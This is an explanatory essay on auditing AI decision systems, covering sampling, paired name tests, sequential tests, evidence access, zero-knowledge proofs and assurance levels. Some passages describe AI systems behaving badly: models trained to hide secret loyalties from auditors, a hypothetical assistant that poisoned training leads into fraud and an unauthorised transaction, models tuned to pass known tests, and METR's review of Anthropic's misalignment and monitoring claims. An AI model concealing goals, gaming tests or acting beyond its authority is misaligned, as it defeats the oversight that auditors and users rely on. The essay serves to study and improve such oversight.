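Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, while recall is the share of relevant documents that the review found, so 1% elusion does not mean 99% recall, though people often read it that way. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. A sample of 1,500 discards contains 10 relevant documents, or 0.67%. This implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. They also explain that estimating recall to within 5 percentage points takes a sample with 385 relevant documents, although many people believe that 385 documents of any kind are enough. If 2% of the collection is relevant, reviewers would have to read about 19,000 documents to find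 that many.

An elusion test also relies on reviewers having correctly sorted the documents they read. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, gives an invented example in which an elusion test puts recall at 76%. Adding samples of the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected lowers the estimate to 37%, mostly because they wrongly rejected so many. Forrest also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave of a real regulatory matter. An elusion test put the first-pass workflow's recall at 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. Courts in two large US cases, one over Uber and the other over insulin prices, have rejected validation by elusion sample alone and required samples of the accepted, rejected and unread documents.

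Ahmadia and Reff work for Relativity, which sells document review software, so their interests differ from Forrest's. But they too normally recommend a random sample of the whole reviewed collection.

Lawyers in this field talk about whether a review is "defensible". According to Ahmadia and colleagues, measured performance and openness about the method make a review defensible, whichever system did the work. The parties should write down beforehand what they will measure, how much uncertainty they accept and what would trigger more work. The law requires a reasonable search rather than a perfect one, so it sets no fixed level of recall. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* describes a recall range of 83% to 99% as "more than adequate for defensibility purposes".

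This is looser than showing that a decision met fixed criteria. Ahmadia and colleagues allow the parties to accept a result below the agreed level if improving it would cost too much. That's reasonable when two litigants both consent, but a lender's applicants don't take part in such a negotiation.

The method is easy to apply to the lender's 10,000 refusals. Suppose a model reads them all and flags 400, and people confirm that 200 of those were wrong. They also check a random 300 of the other 9,600 and find no errors. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged refusals, or 96, could still be wrong. So the auditor can say only that the model caught at least 200 / 296, or about 68%, of the wrong refusals.

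### Changing one attribute

A gap in outcomes between groups could come from the system's treatment of a protected attribute or from other differences between the applicants. A paired test separates these causes by giving the system two applications that differ in one attribute, usually a name that signals race or sex. Economists have long used paired tests on human employers by sending out fictitious résumés.

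Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 in all. The two applicants in a pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

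Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer contain no information about the gap, so the analysis uses only the pairs that split. If b pairs favour the White name and c favour the Black name, McNemar's test computes

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives about 186. The model favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment on large US companies.

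Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names over White names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of a single model.

The net gap can hide a lot of unequal treatment. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but it gave different answers to the two files in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these differences cancelled out in the net gap. Some were probably due to chance, or to the particular names rather than race. If the criterion is that a name must never change a decision, the auditor should look at the 15% as well as the 3-point gap. Running identical files twice would show how much of the 15% is due to chance.

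Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much smaller differences. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models in hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only the names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

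The two audits share one model, Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' test. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled the results from their five models, which could dilute a gap in one of them, and used only 12 basic profiles in each domain. Their result is good evidence against large gaps in these models, but it doesn't show that any particular model has no gap.

The auditors did more than most to show what their test could detect. When they added an artificial disparity of 0.50 to the triage rankings, the analysis estimated it at 0.48, but it could not reliably detect added disparities of 0.10 or less. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid for hiring, but not for lending or triage.

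How the question was asked affected the rankings about as much as the names did. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any demographic effect on the same measure. When the four candidates had identical files apart from their names, the models ranked them as ties every time, and 89% of the time their output included an unprompted remark that the request looked like a test of fairness or bias. An auditor should therefore vary the quality of the files to make the test less obvious, shuffle the order of the candidates, and use the same format as the deployed system.

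Names are also a weak signal of demographic identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites studies showing that models made racist decisions based on dialect alone and that demographic identity could be inferred from the prose of résumés with identifying details removed. A model could pass a test based on names and still respond to dialect or to these cues in the prose.

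A paired test can't replace the impact ratio. Suppose a lender's system penalises seasonal work, and one ethnic group does most of the seasonal jobs in the area. Changing the applicant's name would have no effect, so the system would pass the paired test, but the group's approval rate could still fall well below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

### Checking as decisions come in

An auditor may want to check a lender's system every month as it makes new decisions. Ordinary significance tests assume that the data are tested only once, on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. An auditor who tests ten times as the data accumulate, using a 5% threshold each time, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) proposes a sequential test that stays valid however often the auditor checks the data and whenever they stop.

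In a simple version, the auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that two groups have the same approval rate. Each round uses the next decision from each group and multiplies the money by

1 + λ(a − b)

where a is 1 if the system approves the applicant from group A and 0 if it refuses, b is the same for group B, and λ is the stake, which the auditor chooses before seeing either decision. With a stake of 0.2, the money grows by 20% when only the applicant from A gets a loan, shrinks by 20% when only the applicant from B does, and otherwise stays the same.

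If the approval rates are equal, gains and losses balance on average, so the auditor's expected amount stays at 1. The auditor could still get lucky, but by Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. An auditor who reports a difference only on reaching 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

If the system approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the money grows by about 3% a round on average and reaches 20 after roughly 100 rounds. With rates of 50% and 45%, reaching 20 takes about 1,200 rounds even with the best fixed stake. This version detects only a gap in favour of A. The auditor can cover both directions by betting half the money on each.

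The test in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* will detect any real difference if given enough data. But if the money has not reached 20, that isn't evidence of equal treatment, because the auditor may have seen too few decisions. A sequential test would also have helped the auditor who found one error in 299 refusals and wanted to continue, though it usually needs more decisions than a single test with a well-chosen fixed sample size.

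An auditor who follows ten branches of a lender has ten chances of a false alarm. A simple fix, the Bonferroni correction, is to require the money at any one branch to reach 200 instead of 20. Averaging the money across the branches and stopping when the average reaches 20 is at least as sensitive, because one branch at 200 or two at 100 would be enough. The average shows that there is a problem in at least one branch, and the auditor then has to find out which.

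### People whose group or outcome is unknown

Comparing outcomes between groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Suppose an employer with 1,000 applicants selects 200 of 400 known men, 180 of 400 known women, and 100 of 200 people whose sex is not on file. Among the known applicants, the selection rate for women is 0.90 times the rate for men. The table shows how much the missing data could change that ratio if half of the unknown group are women.

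| Who the 100 selected people of unknown sex are | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All men | 300 of 500 | 180 of 500 | 0.60 |
| Half men, half women | 250 of 500 | 230 of 500 | 0.92 |
| All women | 200 of 500 | 280 of 500 | 1.40 |

The extremes are unlikely, but the auditor needs evidence to exclude them. A common remedy is to guess each person's group from their name, but wrong guesses tend to shrink the measured gap. If the true rates are 60% for men and 40% for women, the groups are the same size and one guess in ten is wrong, the measured rates will be 58% and 42%. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.72, even though the decisions are the same.

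Such data may become scarcer in the US. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex, along with the related record-keeping requirements. Auditors can use these counts for comparison, but the reports cannot replace an audit of a hiring tool because they cover employees rather than applicants.

Outcomes can be missing too. An auditor can use payslips to test whether a refused applicant was over the 43% limit, but can't see whether that person would have repaid the loan. If 4% of approved borrowers default, the auditor can't apply that rate to refused applicants, because the system rejected them for having a higher predicted risk. Some of them will have borrowed elsewhere, but those loans may not show how the whole group would have repaid, because another lender selected the borrowers and probably offered different terms.

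The most direct solution is to approve a few refused applicants at random and see whether they repay. If a lender does this for 100 people and 30 default, it can estimate that about 70% of those it refuses would have repaid, with a confidence interval of roughly 60% to 78%. Whether refusing them was a mistake depends on the default rate the criterion allows. The experiment costs the lender money and leaves 30 people with debts they can't pay. Limiting it to applicants just over the limit would reduce the harm, but the estimate would then apply only to them.

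### When last year's sample no longer applies

A sample describes the system and the applicants of the period it came from. Suppose 1% of a lender's refusals are wrong for the first nine months of a year, and a system update raises this to 9% for the last three. If the number of refusals is the same each month, a random sample from the whole year will give an error rate of about 3%, which is too high for the old version and far too low for the one now in use. An auditor who has a digest of the configuration behind each decision can treat the versions as separate strata. Ahmadia and colleagues say a new validation may be necessary whenever the instructions, the underlying model or the mix of cases changes.

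A change to the system may come from a supplier. During the study behind *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, a provider restricted access to one of the models. The researchers noticed through a "canary" check, kept the data from before the change, and reported one of their analyses with and without that model. A lender can run a similar check by sending a fixed set of old applications through its system every day and looking for changed answers.

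A fixed set of test files can't reveal a change in the applicants. If a local factory closes and thousands of people switch to irregular work, the system may give the same answers to the old files while its error rate on new ones climbs. To catch this rise, the auditor has to keep drawing fresh random samples. After years of fair decisions, a sequential test may also react slowly, because the auditor could have lost most of the imaginary money and would have to win it back first. Starting a new test after every known change avoids this delay, but each new test adds a chance of a false alarm.

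## Who gets access to the evidence, and proof without disclosure

An auditor can sample, re-run or re-judge only the decisions they can access, and the company under audit usually controls that access. The table shows what an auditor of a lending system could do with each of five kinds of access. An auditor may have several kinds at once, or only part of one.

| Access | What an auditor can conclude | What it leaves open |
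| --- | --- | --- |
| Public outputs, such as refusal letters that applicants share | That particular refusals were wrong | How common they are, because the auditor did not choose the cases |
| Queries: the auditor submits files and reads the answers | How the system treats those files, for instance when only the address changes | What was in real applicants' files |
| Logs and documents | Whether recorded decisions met the criteria, and which configuration made them | Anything nobody recorded |
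| Model internals | Whether the model matches the one the lender declared, and sometimes how it reaches an answer | Whether the data it received were true |
| Staff | Why someone made a choice, and where else to look | Whether the answers are correct, until the auditor confirms them |

### Is query access enough?

The debate over access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside auditors of the most advanced models could do little more than send queries, which researchers call black-box access. White-box access also lets auditors inspect the model's weights and internal activity and train it further, while grey-box access allows only some of this. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

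Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal a failure but no finite number of them can rule failures out. The results also depend on what the auditor thought to try, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them. Internal access offers another kind of evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence than a batch of harmless-looking answers. (The classifier might simply be too weak, though.)

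The argument is strongest for rare failures. For a criterion about a rate, an auditor can learn a lot without opening the model, since 299 randomly sampled refusals with no errors support an error rate below 1% regardless of how the model works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the answers show how the system would behave in practice. This is true only if the auditor queries the system in use.

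In later experiments, queries worked better than the 2024 paper might suggest. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that used the model's internals helped on some of the easier models, but none matched those three overall. One that steered the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

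Part of that gap arose because the investigator often made poor use of the evidence a tool gave it. The most successful tool also sent raw text without the usual chat format, which a customer with only a chat window can't do. Even with that tool, the investigator missed the behaviour in 42% of runs.

Queries worked better on smaller models that resemble credit scorecards. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict outcomes after a stroke, and included eight models with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for the task found all 24 flaws. For two neural networks, seeing the weights barely improved the AI's description of the model.

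The AI also reported far too many problems. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of all 1,089 matched nothing the researchers could find in the model. The instructions had named the three kinds of flaw to look for, so the 96% success rate is weak evidence that the AI would find flaws nobody has thought of.

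These results weaken the case for opening the model to learn how it behaves, but not the case for access to logs and documents. Querying the model in December, however many times, cannot show which income figure the lender used in March or whether its staff knew the figure was old.

### When another company holds the evidence

The lender may be unable to hand over everything, even if it wants to. It might keep the application and the refusal letter, while a software supplier holds the instructions and thresholds, an AI company holds the model, and a credit bureau holds the data behind the score. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes this as a growing gap in the EU, where the law increasingly makes an organisation answerable for decisions it often lacks the evidence to explain. Business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not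 the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that nobody sees the whole of a complex system. A developer's staff have the deepest access, but outside researchers and users may encounter behaviour that never appeared in testing.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) analyses a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

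| Investigator | Evidence it can reach | What it can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm | Prompts, logs, retrieved documents, records of tool use | A suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and the policy checks ran as configured (medium confidence) |
| The model provider | Weights and training data | The behaviour traces back to poisoned training examples (high confidence) |
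| A regulator | Harmful outputs and whatever the others hand over | The behaviour was systematic, but its cause is unclear (low confidence) |

The provider reaches the most confident conclusion, but it may also be at fault. If its tests had cleared the training data, the firm and the regulator would have had no way to check the result. The provider has also updated the model by the time the regulator investigates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the model version, configuration and retrieved data that produced it. They have not yet tested their framework in real investigations.

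A lender can deal with some of this in advance through its contracts, which could require suppliers to attach a configuration digest to every answer, give notice of changes, keep old versions for as long as applicants can complain, and give the lender's auditor access. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get all of that from a large AI company. It should then ask whether it can defend decisions made with that company's model.

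### What an audit of X's code could and could not trace

The social network X released much of the code behind its "For You" timeline in 2023 and updated it in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much an outsider could learn from the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started with the code that assembles the timeline and traced each component back to its inputs, excluding code that the current product never calls.

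Some rules were fully visible. The main ranking pipeline drops every post more than 48 hours old. If X uses the default settings, a reply from someone the viewer doesn't follow has its score multiplied by 0.75 twice, leaving 56% of it. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer could establish that those boosts no longer run.

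The checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, but X did not release the model, so nobody can tell from the code whether paying raises a post's score. This is one of 13 places where running code depends on something X did not publish. Thirty weights determine how much each predicted reaction, such as a like or a reply, counts towards a post's rank, and all of them are set to zero in the public code. X's language model, Grok, can label posts as spam or low quality, but X did not publish its prompts or the definitions of those labels. Another Grok label records a post's political leaning. The released code does not use it for ranking, but Bekavac and Mayer could not determine whether unreleased services do.

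Old code also contained 36 references to settings that no longer exist, which the researchers would have mistaken for further dead ends if they had not checked whether the code still ran. Their check covers only the published code, which may differ from what X runs. X also published a rewritten system in January 2026, which they did not analyse.

To fill the gaps, Bekavac and Mayer ask for the settings used in production, Grok's prompts and error rates, a list of which parts of the code run, and releases that stay current with the production system. They also suggest scoring matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off. An auditor who could run that test would learn more about whether paying increases reach than from reading all 615,000 lines of code.

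### Checking that the audited system is the one in use

A system under audit may behave differently from the one in use, so an auditor needs evidence that they are the same. Three checks help, and they work best together.

The auditor should choose which cases to check, and the lender should not know which ones while it can still change them. The lender first deposits a digest of its complete list of refusals and the files behind them, and the auditor then picks files at random. If the lender had altered 5% of the files, a random sample of 60 would include at least one altered file about 95% of the time. Comparing files with payslips can reveal alterations, and checking against applicants' refusal letters or the credit bureau's records can reveal missing files.

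The lender deposits a digest of its system configuration before it learns what the auditor will test. If it later supplies a cleaned-up version, the digest will not match. The auditor can make commitments too. Liu and Yang fixed their judging rules and the key to the planted flaws before their first run, and they disclosed the seven points they had amended before then. An auditor of a lender could deposit a digest of the test files and the pass mark, so that neither side could later change them without detection.

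**Comparison with production records.** A lender could commit to one system and run another, so the auditor takes decisions from live use and runs the same files through the audited copy. If 3% of files normally get a different answer on a second run, the auditor should expect about 12 mismatches among 400 past decisions. Forty would be strong evidence that a different system made the decisions, or that the log left out something that affected them.

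Fourteen mismatches would not prove that the two are the same. If the systems treated only 1% of applicants differently, that would add about four mismatches, too few to distinguish from chance. The auditor should therefore include many borderline files, and many from any group that a hidden difference might affect. A regulator could also have volunteers apply in the ordinary way, then send identical files to the audited copy.

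### The case for secrecy and the case for inspection

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A competitor or a criminal could use a leaked model, and nobody can recall it. Logs contain personal data. Some rules stop working once people know them. Bekavac and Mayer accept that coordinated groups could evade X's moderation rules if X published them in full. A fraudster with a copy of a lender's model could try thousands of false applications until one passed.

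Auditors can reply that a company with something to hide would give the same reasons. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders cannot judge whether X's omissions are justified, because X withholds the evidence for that too. Casper and colleagues note that without a legal duty to provide access, developers have strong incentives to restrict it. Brundage and colleagues report that outside access to the most advanced systems still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to querying them.

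Auditors can inspect a model without receiving a copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe how auditors could run their own tests through a remote interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work in secure rooms at the developer's premises. Auditors would also be legally bound to confidentiality, as financial auditors are. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

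Each of these arrangements can leak information. An auditor might reconstruct some of the weights from enough well-chosen outputs from a remote interface. One sensible compromise is to match access to the stakes, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) does for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. It considers queries and minimal information suitable for a minor update to a model, and grey-box access with substantial information suitable for a large jump in capability.

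### How a zero-knowledge proof works

For some questions the auditor may not need to see the model at all. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner of a secret model show that it produced a particular result while revealing nothing else about it. For a loan refusal, it works roughly like this:

1. **Commit.** The lender publishes a commitment to its model, a short value like a digest that fixes the model without disclosing it.
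2. **State the computation.** The claim is that the committed model, given this application, outputs "refuse". In symbols, C(x, w) = y, where x is the application, w the secret weights, y the refusal and C the calculation, rewritten as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. A table of permitted inputs and outputs handles steps that don't fit this form.
3. **Run it.** The lender runs the calculation, encodes all the intermediate values as polynomials, and commits to those too.
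4. **Answer a challenge.** The auditor asks for the values of the polynomials at a few random points. A hash of the commitments can supply the random points instead, so the lender can produce the whole proof without a live exchange.
5. **Check.** The auditor tests whether the answers fit the commitments and the stated calculation.

A few points are enough because two different polynomials rarely agree. If their degree is at most one million, they can have the same value at no more than one million points. With 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, a check at a random point would miss the difference less than once in 10³¹ tries. The lender also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the values it reveals disclose nothing about the weights.

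*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) builds this into an audit procedure called ZKMLOps. In its example, a bank must show that its credit scores come from an approved model. The commitment covers the weights, the compiled calculation and any lookup tables, so a change to any of them invalidates earlier proofs. A second commitment fixes the set of approved inputs. The auditor receives both commitments, the proof and a key for checking it, but not the model.

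For a simple scoring model with 110 parameters, one of the two proof tools Scaramuzza and colleagues tested took about 0.6 seconds to make a 33-kilobyte proof and 0.15 seconds to check it. Making the proof took more than 100,000 times as long as running the model, but 0.6 seconds is short enough for an audit. A proof for an image model with 3.5 million parameters took about 8 seconds. They also tried proving only one decision in a thousand, which cut the average overhead per decision about 400-fold but left the other 999 without a proof.

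### Proofs for large language models

Zero-knowledge proofs have advanced very quickly for larger models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still called them infeasible for large models. By November, Anthropic's FlashProve could prove answers from a model with 400.7 billion parameters, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system. The figures below come from different hardware and tasks, so they show the scale of the resources needed but don't rank the systems. The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

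| System | Model size | Time to make a proof | Weights stay hidden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZKMLOps | 110 parameters | 0.6 seconds per decision | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Sable costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, but it suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only that a single token was the model's top-ranked one. It does not check random sampling or detect whether someone has cut a reply short. A one-token check might be all an auditor needs for a lending model that always outputs its top-ranked token and answers with one word.

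Both systems prove a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary model arithmetic involves rounding that varies from run to run. Sable's version picks the same top token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. A lender that wants exact proofs therefore has to make its real decisions with the whole-number version. Even in small models, rounding can affect results near a limit. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the conversion error at up to 0.1%, which could turn a debt ratio of 43.02% into one below 43%.

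Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove answers from the ordinary version of a model by checking random pieces of the computation and allowing for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering the share that can be skipped from a half to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The fastest version of the method took 450 seconds of computing on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not finished proving that the method hides the model's weights.

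### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows only that the stated computation was done correctly. Like a re-run, it can succeed even if the recorded income is out of date or the rule is unlawful. Proofs can cover statistics such as an impact ratio, but only for the decisions the lender included in its commitment. A standard such as "reasonable care" can't be proved this way, because nobody can write it as additions and multiplications.

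Scaramuzza and colleagues also warn of a "deployment integrity gap". A company could commit to the approved model and produce proofs from it on request, but use a different model for its customers. They suggest closing the gap with special hardware that attests to which software is running, or with a hash chain of every input and output. Hardware attestation adds far less overhead than proofs, with reported slowdowns of roughly 5% to 113%, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker.

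With a small model, the lender could prove every decision. At 0.6 seconds each, proving 10,000 refusals would take less than two hours on one desktop computer. If each refusal letter came with its proof, a hidden second model would be of little use, because the lender could not produce a valid proof for a refusal the approved model would not have made. The letter would also have to state the income used in the proof, so the applicant could spot an outdated figure.

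## What an auditor can conclude, and who can rely on it

Most people who rely on an audit read only a short conclusion and never see the evidence behind it, so they need to know how much checking the auditor did. ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The auditor does less work for limited assurance and accepts a higher risk.

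Suppose a lender states that at most 1% of its refusals in 2027 were wrong. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor might test how the lender keeps its income records up to date and check a random sample of refusals against applicants' payslips. The conclusion then takes a positive form, such as "In our opinion, the lender's statement is correct in all material respects." To give limited assurance, the auditor might interview the lending manager, compare refusal rates from quarter to quarter and read a few files. The conclusion then takes a negative form, such as "Nothing we found leads us to believe that the statement is materially wrong."

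Finding nothing means little if the auditor did little work, but readers can easily mistake the second sentence for the first. XRB therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. Readers need the summary because limited assurance ranges from just above trivial to just below reasonable. If the auditor comes across a sign of error, such as the manager mentioning that nobody has updated incomes since the spring, the auditor must investigate until it is clear whether the lender's statement is materially wrong.

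Neither level corresponds to a percentage. A random sample of 299 refusals with no errors gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, but that figure allows only for bad luck in the sampling. The auditor could also have misread the policy or accepted forged payslips. XRB divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into inherent risk (how prone the information is to error), control risk (the chance that the company's own checks miss an error) and detection risk (the chance that the auditor misses it too). Financial auditors often multiply the three:

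40% × 50% × 10% = 2%

If the lender stopped refreshing its income data, control risk might rise from 50% to 100%. The auditor would then have to cut detection risk to 5%, probably by checking more payslips, to keep overall risk at 2%. XRB treats these risks as matters of judgement, so the formula is more useful for deciding where to do more work than for reporting a number.

### Clean, qualified, adverse or no conclusion

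An audit can have one of four outcomes. In the table's example, a firm states that a manager approved in advance every payment above 10,000 that its AI agent made in 2027. Bank statements show 2,000 such payments.

| Outcome | When it applies | What the auditor found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | The evidence is adequate and shows no material error | A valid approval for all 2,000 payments |
| Qualified | There is a material problem, but it is confined to part of the subject | Valid approvals for 1,960 payments; an outage destroyed the records for the other 40 |
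| Adverse | Material errors are pervasive | No manager approved 600 of the payments |
| No conclusion (a disclaimer) | So much evidence is missing that it could hide pervasive errors | Every entry reads "approved: yes", but none names the approver |

In a qualified conclusion, the auditor says that the statement is correct "except for" the problem described. The problem can be missing evidence, as in the table, or an error the auditor has confirmed. Adverse conclusions and disclaimers are easier to confuse. An adverse conclusion means that the auditor found the firm's statement to be wrong, while a disclaimer means only that the auditor could not establish whether it was right.

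An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who rely on the conclusion. Suppose two of the 2,000 payments lacked prior approval. Few readers would care if they were electricity bills of 10,050 that a manager approved an hour late, but most would care if one was a payment of 900,000 to a company owned by the person who requested it. Small errors can also add up, so XRB has auditors keep a running total of all errors that are not clearly trivial.

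"In all material respects" allows for some mistakes. If a lender states that no more than 1% of its refusals are wrong, it can still get a clean conclusion after wrongly refusing 100 of 10,000 people. A bank that buys the lender's loans can reasonably rely on that conclusion, but a refused applicant can't use it to settle their own case.

Readers also have to check whether the conclusion is about the firm's conduct or its statement about that conduct. If the firm admits that 600 payments lacked approval, its statement is accurate even though its conduct broke the rule. XRB normally requires the auditor to write the conclusion about the payments, which leads to a qualified or adverse conclusion. But the terms of the engagement may require a conclusion about the statement. The auditor then gives an unqualified conclusion and adds a paragraph drawing attention to the breach.

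The auditor has to consider relevant events up to the date of the report, but has no duty to keep testing afterwards. A clean report on last year's refusals gives no assurance about a model the lender installs next month.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A conclusion can be probably right even if no one has demonstrated it. One example is a review of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

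Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the danger that the company's models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Three of its eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

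Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also read some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

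Some invented numbers show how both halves of that verdict can be true. Suppose a reviewer starts out 90% sure that the risk is low. The company's methods report "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. After reading a report of "low", the reviewer should be

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 93%

sure. The conclusion is very probably right, but the reviewer believed it almost as strongly before opening the report. If the methods reported "low" only 5% of the time when the risk was high, the same calculation would give about 99.4%. The remaining doubt would fall from 10% to 0.6%, and most of the reviewer's confidence would then come from the company's evidence.

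If the risk is low mainly because today's models are limited, a more capable model could raise it even with equally good safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft.

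METR (2026) also examined the risk that AI could speed up AI research dangerously, and found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same models could therefore pass a criterion about catastrophic risk and fail one about the threshold.

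These reviews all test claims about a company's systems, but none establishes whether a particular AI decision, such as a payment a Claude agent sent, met its criteria.

They also don't fit neatly into the four outcomes, none of which allows for a best guess. An auditor bound by ISAE 3000 who shared METR's view could not give a clean conclusion on a claim that Anthropic had ruled out dangerous misalignment, even if the auditor thought such misalignment very unlikely. METR has said in the past that it did not mean to claim it had audited anything.

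Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risks from powerful AI models. Companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. In XRB's terms, Cotra doubts that these risks have suitable criteria, such as a lender's 43% limit, which must exist before an auditor can accept an assurance engagement.

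### Relying on evidence that readers cannot see

The auditor may also have seen good evidence that nobody else can examine. METR had much deeper access for a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic hosted a METR team for about eleven weeks, with a total workload equal to about two and a half full-time jobs. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

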